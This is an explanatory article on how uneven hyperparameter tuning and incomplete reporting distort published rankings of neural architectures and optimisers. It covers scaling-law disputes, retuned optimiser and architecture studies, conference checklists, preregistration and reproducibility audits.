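The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long warm-up for every model size, and the small models had barely finished it when their compute ran out. The large batches also left small models with only a few hundred updates. Both choices hurt small models more than large ones, which made the line steeper.

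Counting the last layer accounts for 38% to 48% of the total change, and the training settings for the rest. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also examines which parts of the model each study counted. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the learning-rate decay was responsible, but correcting it moved the exponent by only 0.03. One of their own three estimates was also off because the program that fitted the curve stopped too early, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

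If one of the two laws had come from a new architecture, readers could easily have credited the architecture with the difference in slope.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the LSTM and the transformer this way, using models with between 1.6 and 29 million weights. For each family, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes in short runs, then fitted a formula that gives the learning rate for any size. The slope α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. A transformer with components from 2017 had a slope of 0.089, so later refinements hardly changed the slope.

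The transformer's lead at the tested sizes is large enough to be convincing, but how large it would be at much larger scales is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute used by leading models in 2023, about five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments, and estimated that all the changes since the LSTM had made training 3,360 times as efficient. If the difference between the two slopes is 25% smaller or larger, that estimate ranges from 485 to 35,860 times.

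Imperfect tuning is a more serious concern than statistical error, which is at most 0.001 for each slope. Gundlach and colleagues tuned only the learning rate separately for each model size. They backpropagated the LSTM's errors through only 32 tokens at every size, and on Enwik8 an LSTM trained with a longer window had overcome its deficit. They acknowledge that tuning the LSTM more fully at every size could change its slope.

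### Retuned optimisers

The most thorough retuning studies of language-model pretraining compare optimisers on one kind of transformer. They show how weak the usual baselines are, but provide only indirect evidence about architectures.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) retested ten optimizers whose inventors had typically reported training models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW. On models with up to about 500 million weights, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no further change did. They then retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values depended on the size of the model or dataset. For models with 1.2 billion weights, they predicted those values from fitted formulas.

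None of the alternative optimisers was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion weights the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Many earlier studies had used the training recipe published with GPT-3. On a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, which matches the largest speedup claimed for the alternatives. A new architecture with a well-chosen learning rate would gain the same false advantage over a transformer trained with the old recipe. An experiment on optimisers cannot show how much of the published gains from new architectures came about this way.

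The rankings were also sensitive to tuning. Doubling the learning rate of Soap, one of the fastest optimisers, from its best value erased its lead over Mars, a slower one. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion but 0.1 for AdamW.

Later studies dispute that the advantage shrinks as models grow. When Qiu and colleagues scaled the learning rate by µP and the weight decay in proportion to 1/width, Muon, Soap and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With the wrong scaling, their advantage quickly disappeared. Wen and colleagues had checked their formulas with a full search at 1.2 billion weights, but only for AdamW. If the formula for Muon was less accurate, they would have underestimated Muon's speed at that size.

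Wen and colleagues also predicted from their fits that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a modified Muon, which controls the size of the weights differently, kept a 20–30% advantage at 1.2 billion weights. At 8 billion, it finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. This does not directly test the prediction, because the optimiser had changed and the researchers chose the settings of both 8-billion-weight runs by hand.

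Thoroughly tuned studies can still disagree on the winner. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a separate study with extensive tuning, Mars and AdEMAMix beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason for the disagreement is batch size, which was at most 100,000 tokens in that study's most carefully tuned experiments and at least 400,000 in their own.

### Retuned architectures

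A few recent studies tune competing architectures separately. *Depth Memory* (2026) compares ways of passing information between a transformer's layers and tries several learning rates for each. In models with 400 million weights, the paper's own design had a loss of 2.4913 at a learning rate of 0.001, and a rival called AttnRes had 2.5064. At 0.002, the rival was slightly ahead, with 2.4950 against 2.4957. If each uses its better rate, the new design leads by 0.0037, about a quarter of its lead at 0.001. In models with 1.5 billion weights, both designs did best at 0.001, and the new one led by 0.0116.

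Allen-Zhu's larger study covers 64 training runs of transformers and three recurrent families: Mamba-2, gated linear attention (GLA) and Gated DeltaNet. Allen-Zhu searched a wide range of learning rates for each configuration, then did full runs with the best two or three. The retuned 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 percentage points higher than one Nvidia had trained on the same data for the same number of tokens.

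Allen-Zhu mainly wanted to test Canon layers, which mix each token's numbers with those of the three tokens before it. The table shows average accuracy on 13 standard benchmarks after a trillion tokens:

| Network | 1.3 billion weights | With Canon | 8 billion weights | With Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 | 58.9 | 66.9 | 67.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 67.3 | 67.2 |
| GLA | 56.9 | 59.7 | 67.6 | 68.0 |
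| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0 | 59.4 | 68.0 | 68.2 |

At 8 billion weights, Canon raises the transformer's average score by 0.8 points, much less than the 2.5 points by which the retuned baseline beats Nvidia's. The two figures average slightly different sets of benchmarks, and tuning may not explain all of the 2.5-point gap. Still, a paper that compared a Canon transformer with Nvidia's published score would probably have made Canon's effect look several times larger than it is.

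Allen-Zhu could not afford to repeat runs with new seeds, but the transformer results are consistent. Both Canon runs beat both plain runs at three sizes with a trillion tokens, and at the smallest size with two trillion. If Canon made no difference and the runs were independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 6⁴, or 1 in 1,296.

The order of the four families is less certain. Each score in the table combines the best result on each benchmark from two or three learning rates. At 1.3 billion weights, the recurrent networks were trained at three rates and the transformers at two. The recurrent networks also got two to three times as many weight updates from the same number of tokens.

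In an earlier study of models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on only 100 billion tokens, careful tuning left almost no difference between most of these architectures, and Canon's benefit was smaller than the variation between random seeds. A tie between tuned models at that scale can therefore mean that the experiment was too small to separate them. The later runs used better data and at least ten times as many tokens, and Allen-Zhu cannot say which change made the differences visible.

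Even the largest runs gave different rankings on different tests. Most of the recurrent networks matched or beat the plain transformer on the standard average. But when 500 unrelated tokens separated a person's birth year from the question about it, the recurrent networks answered correctly 72% to 98% of the time, compared with at least 99.5% for the transformers.

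## What should a comparison report and release?

Reproducing a comparison can mean rerunning the original code and getting the same scores. Dodge and colleagues use the term to mean repeating the experiment with a new implementation and reaching the same conclusion about which architecture is better. Unequal tuning can make that conclusion unreliable even when the scores can be reproduced. If a team tried 200 configurations of its own network and ten of the baseline, rerunning the published code with the published settings will give the same scores and the same unreliable ranking.

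Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, similarly distinguish exact from broad reproducibility, and one of their own results shows the difference. They used random search to design a recurrent network for Penn Treebank that reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than the 55.7 published for a network designed by DARTS. Their code reproduces this result with the original seeds, but when they repeated the whole search with new seeds, they got 56.5, worse than DARTS.

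### What papers used to leave out

In 2019 Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 50 experimental papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing, and checked what each one reported.

| Item | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Best hyperparameter settings | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Validation scores | 24% |
| Running time | 14% |
| Search method | 14% |
| Distribution of scores | 10% |
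| Number of trials | 10% |
| Search bounds | 8% |

Most authors reported the settings of the winning network but said very little about the search that found them. In nine papers out of ten, a reader could not tell whether the authors had tried five configurations or five hundred.

Documentation was also poor in AI research more widely. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites a survey of 400 papers from two general AI conferences. None documented everything needed to reproduce the work, and papers typically included only 20–30% of the necessary information.

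Li and Talwalkar audited 12 papers on automatic architecture search from three top machine-learning conferences in 2018 and 2019. They looked for the search code, the code for training the final network, the random seeds, and a record of any further hyperparameter tuning. Six papers came with search code and seven with training code, but none came with seeds, so none was exactly reproducible. For two of the seven papers with training code, the final network had also been tuned further, with no record of how.

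Missing seeds matter less for a ranking than missing tuning records. Li and Talwalkar note that the other three items are enough to test whether a result holds in a new run. Seeds help only if the code is deterministic, and the DARTS code for CIFAR-10 was not.

### What to report, and which error it exposes

| Item | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Search space, with the bounds of every hyperparameter | A range that misses one family's good settings |
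| Search method | Expert manual tuning for one family and a coarse grid for the other |
| Number of trials for each family, including development runs | More attempts for one family |
| Selection rule | Choosing by test score, or keeping the best of several seeds |
| Validation score of each chosen configuration | A search that overfitted the validation data |
| Results of all trials, including failures | A lucky best score, or a family that rarely trains well |
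| Seeds, and the spread across repeated runs | A lead no larger than seed noise |
| Computing time per trial and in total | Equal trials that gave one family far more computing time |
| Whether the authors retuned each baseline or copied its score | An old training recipe compared with a new one |

Most of these items come from a checklist that Dodge and colleagues published with their survey. The checklist also includes the hardware, the data splits, a link to the code, and a tuning curve or similar summary of how scores vary with the number of trials. It omits the source of the baseline scores, although copied scores caused some of the largest errors in published rankings.

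A comparison should report both the number of trials and the computing time, as the random-search baselines for DARTS show. The DARTS paper compared its method on Penn Treebank with the best of eight random architectures, which had a perplexity of 59.4. Li and Talwalkar stopped poor candidates early, which let them try over 300 random architectures in no more computing time, and reached 56.4. This reduced DARTS's lead over random search from 3.7 points to 0.7. Reporting only computing time would have made the original comparison look equal.

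The network a team publishes can depend on its selection rule. The DARTS procedure produces several candidate networks and keeps one of them after a short training run. When Li and Talwalkar repeated it on CIFAR-10, the candidate that ranked first of four after 100 epochs ranked last after 600, with an error of 3.05%, compared with 2.77% for the best candidate. If authors state how long they trained the candidates before choosing one, readers can tell when this kind of mistake is possible.

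Published validation scores also help anyone who reimplements a model. On GLUE, the top entries' test scores can differ by a tenth of a percentage point, while a model's validation and test scores can differ by a full point or more. Without a published validation score, a researcher has to submit to the leaderboard to find out whether a new implementation works, which uses up test evaluations. Dodge and colleagues praise a follow-up to BERT that reported the validation scores from all its random restarts, so that readers could see how much experimentation was done and how widely the scores varied.

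### A filled-in example

Suppose a team proposes a new family of image networks and reports the following comparison with an older baseline. The searches are unrealistically small to keep the arithmetic short.

| Item | New family | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates searched | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| Search method | Random | Random |
| Trials | 8 | 4 |
| Earlier development runs | 30, by hand | None |
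| Selection rule | Best validation accuracy | Best validation accuracy |
| Validation accuracy of all trials (%) | Failed, 78.4, 80.9, 82.0, 83.0, 83.5, 84.0, 85.4 | 81.2, 83.1, 84.3, 84.7 |
| Learning rate of the best trial | 0.002 | 0.0009 |
| Test accuracy, mean of five seeds (%) | 85.0 | 84.3 |
| Standard deviation between seeds | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Computing time per trial | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Source of the score | Team's own run | Retuned by the team |

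A leaderboard would show only the test scores, 85.0 and 84.3. Seed noise cannot explain the 0.7-point lead, because the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/5), or about 0.13. Test accuracy is 0.4 points below validation accuracy for both families, so there is no sign that one search overfitted the validation data more than the other.

The extra trials could explain the lead. If both families had the same score distribution, the new one would have the best validation score with probability 8/12, or two times in three. Because the team lists every trial, a reader can estimate what the new family would have scored with only four. Eight trials form 70 different sets of four, and the average of their best scores is

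(1 × 82.0 + 4 × 83.0 + 10 × 83.5 + 20 × 84.0 + 35 × 85.4) / 70 = 84.5

The baseline's best score from four trials is 84.7, so the new family's lead disappears when both families have the same number of trials. The failed trial counts as the lowest score here. If the team had left it out, the same calculation with seven trials would give 84.7, and the families would appear tied.

Four trials are too few to show that the baseline is better, but readers can use the table to choose further trials. The baseline did best near the top of its range, and the new family's range extended ten times higher, so better settings for the baseline may lie above 0.001. Each trial there would take only an hour. The team spent 24 hours searching the new family and four on the baseline, not counting the 30 development runs.

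A reader can therefore conclude that this trained network beats this trained baseline on the benchmark, but the table gives no good reason to prefer the new architecture family.

### What conferences ask for in 2026

The 2026 paper template for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, includes a checklist that authors must fill in. They state whether the paper specifies the hyperparameters and how they chose them, and whether it reports error bars or other information on statistical significance. Under the checklist's guidelines, authors should explain what the error bars measure, such as variation from different starting weights or data splits. They should also report the computing time of each run, an estimate of the total, and whether the whole project used more than the paper reports, for example on failed experiments. The guidelines also call for scripts for both the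 baselines and the new method.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language processing, tells authors to report the results of hyperparameter searches, including searches that stopped early or did not lead to the best score. Authors should say whether each score comes from a single run, an average or the best of several runs, and give the validation score of any model they test. The computing budget they report should cover all experiments, not only the final ones.

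However, neither checklist has an explicit question about the number of trials for each family, the search bounds, or whether the authors copied the baseline scores. An earlier checklist for language-processing conferences, based on the one by Dodge and colleagues, had separate questions about the bounds and the number of trials. The current version has one question about the experimental setup and the search. The authors in the invented example could answer "yes" to it if they named random search and listed the best settings.

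Conferences mostly enforce whether authors fill in the checklist. NeurIPS rejects papers before review if they have no checklist, and ACL Rolling Review does the same if authors systematically fail to point to a relevant section or give a reason. Both generally accept an honest "no" with a justification, such as NeurIPS's example that error bars would take too much computation.

### Do checklists improve reporting?

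Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed checklist answers from 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Accepted papers had higher reporting rates than the 2018 sample on eight of ten items. This suggests that the checklist helped, but the comparison is biased towards the later papers, because Dodge and colleagues read the 2018 papers themselves, whereas the later figures come from authors' own answers. Rates barely changed across the four conferences, so any improvement came early and then stopped.

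Some of the answers are wrong. At NeurIPS 2019, authors said that their code was available for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when counting only cases that a reviewer had checked. Magnusson and colleagues also found that submissions with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, but that those with "yes" to every question fell below this trend. They suspect that some authors ticked every box without checking whether the answers were true.

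Publishing the answers has not solved this problem. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined the public checklists of EMNLP 2025. For 44.9% of the "no" answers that needed an explanation, authors left it blank or wrote at most ten words. In 281 of 1,809 main-conference papers, the answers contradicted each other. For example, authors answered that they had run no experiments but had reported the experimental setup.

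These figures exaggerate the problem for tuning. A ten-word explanation can be adequate, and the contradictions may be slips. The questions about experiments also had the fewest inadequate explanations, and only 2.8% of papers contradicted themselves on those questions. But Jinnath and Zhao did not measure how often the section an author cites contains the promised information, so the true rate of useful reporting could be lower than the answers imply.

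There is even less evidence on whether checklists make results more reproducible. According to *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), most studies judge checklists by reporting quality, not by whether anyone reproduced the results.

Automated checking of the answers has a similar weakness. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which a language model compared authors' answers with their manuscripts. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* that, in an adversarial test, the assistant rated rewritten explanations more favourably although the manuscripts had not changed. The assistant did not run code, so it could not tell whether the authors had done what they described.

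### Trial logs and preregistration

A shared log of all trials would be harder to fill in carelessly. Dodge and colleagues cite a 2018 proposal by Sculley and others that researchers record results throughout a project in a time-stamped document, as other experimental scientists do. If the tuning software added an entry whenever a run started, the log would include the development runs and failures that authors tend to forget. Readers could then count the trials for each family, see when the team narrowed a search space, and draw tuning curves for the trials that came from random search. The log would still omit any runs made outside the software.

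Preregistration means publishing the plan of an experiment before running it. For a comparison of architectures, the plan would fix each family's search space, the number of trials, the selection rule and the test for a difference. Fixing the number of trials would prevent a team from adding more until its own model wins. Suppose two families have the same score distribution and a team runs 20 random trials of the baseline. If the team then keeps trying configurations of the new family, the new family's best score will pass the baseline's within 20 trials half of the time and within 180 trials 90% of the time.

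Preregistration would suit a retest of existing architectures better than the development of a new one. Researchers developing an architecture need to experiment before they know what to compare, so they have already tuned their model by the time they can write a plan. A plan can also commit a team to a poor search range for the baseline's hyperparameters. In that case, the team should still run and report the planned comparison, then add a wider search labeled as unplanned.

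### Leaderboards that retune and independent reruns

A leaderboard can run the same hyperparameter search on every entry, as TabArena and RelArena-α do, instead of leaving the tuning to each model's inventors. The shared budget may be too small for some models, as it may have been for RelGNN, so the organisers should publish all the trials to let inventors show where the search was inadequate.

Some conferences now have AI agents rerun the code of accepted papers. Dong and colleagues ran such an audit for the 2026 STAI-X conference, covering 133 tables and figures from 36 papers. Authors first stated which results their code should reproduce and within what tolerance. An agent then inspected and ran the code, and human reviewers decided which problems to send back.

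The audit raised 20 issues in ten papers, including missing code, errors and mismatches between code and paper. Authors responded with corrections or explanations, and reviewers closed all 20, although some results remained only partly verified. The agent could not reproduce 85 results at first, but it judged that 68 of them needed no action from the authors, who may, for example, have been unable to share private data. Three of the 48 successful checks still revealed something to fix.

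Auditors also make mistakes. Dong and colleagues describe a similar project at ICML 2026 in which a rerun compared running times in different units, so the project's organisers withdrew their claim that a paper was wrong.

Such audits mainly test whether the code produces the published numbers. The invented comparison above would pass, since its code would reproduce 85.0 and 84.3. To test the ranking, an auditor would have to extend the baseline's hyperparameter search, which takes more computing time and some knowledge of the baseline.

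Researchers who do that work now have a better place to publish it. In 2026 NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge one of its official tracks, for which the journal TMLR reviews the papers first. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* welcomes confirmations as well as failures, and studies that test whether a claim holds beyond the original experiment. Confirmations matter because if only failed retests were published, published rankings would look less reliable than they are.

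### Costs for small groups and gaps in the search space

Small research groups could reasonably object to some of these demands, because requiring every paper to retune every baseline would exclude many groups. Li and Talwalkar spent several months and tens of thousands of dollars on their experiments and concluded that the field needed either more computing power or cheaper methods to compare its results properly.

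Reporting takes far less work than retuning. Dodge and colleagues stress that their checklist asks authors for results they already have, not for more experiments. Providing a file with each trial's settings and score takes little effort if the software saves it automatically. A group that lacks the resources to retune a baseline can copy its score, say that it did, and give the original tuning budget if known. Full reporting can also help a small group by showing that its model beat the baseline with fewer trials. Magnusson and colleagues suggest giving authors an extra week after the paper deadline to submit code and appendices.

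The more serious limitation is that complete reporting cannot repair a badly chosen search space. In the invented example, readers can suspect the problem from the trial list because the baseline's best learning rate was near the edge of its range. But a trial list gives no such sign for settings the team never varied, such as the unwritten expert choices in matrix factorisation. Someone who knows the baseline well has to notice the omission, and can then use the released code to add the setting and repeat the search.
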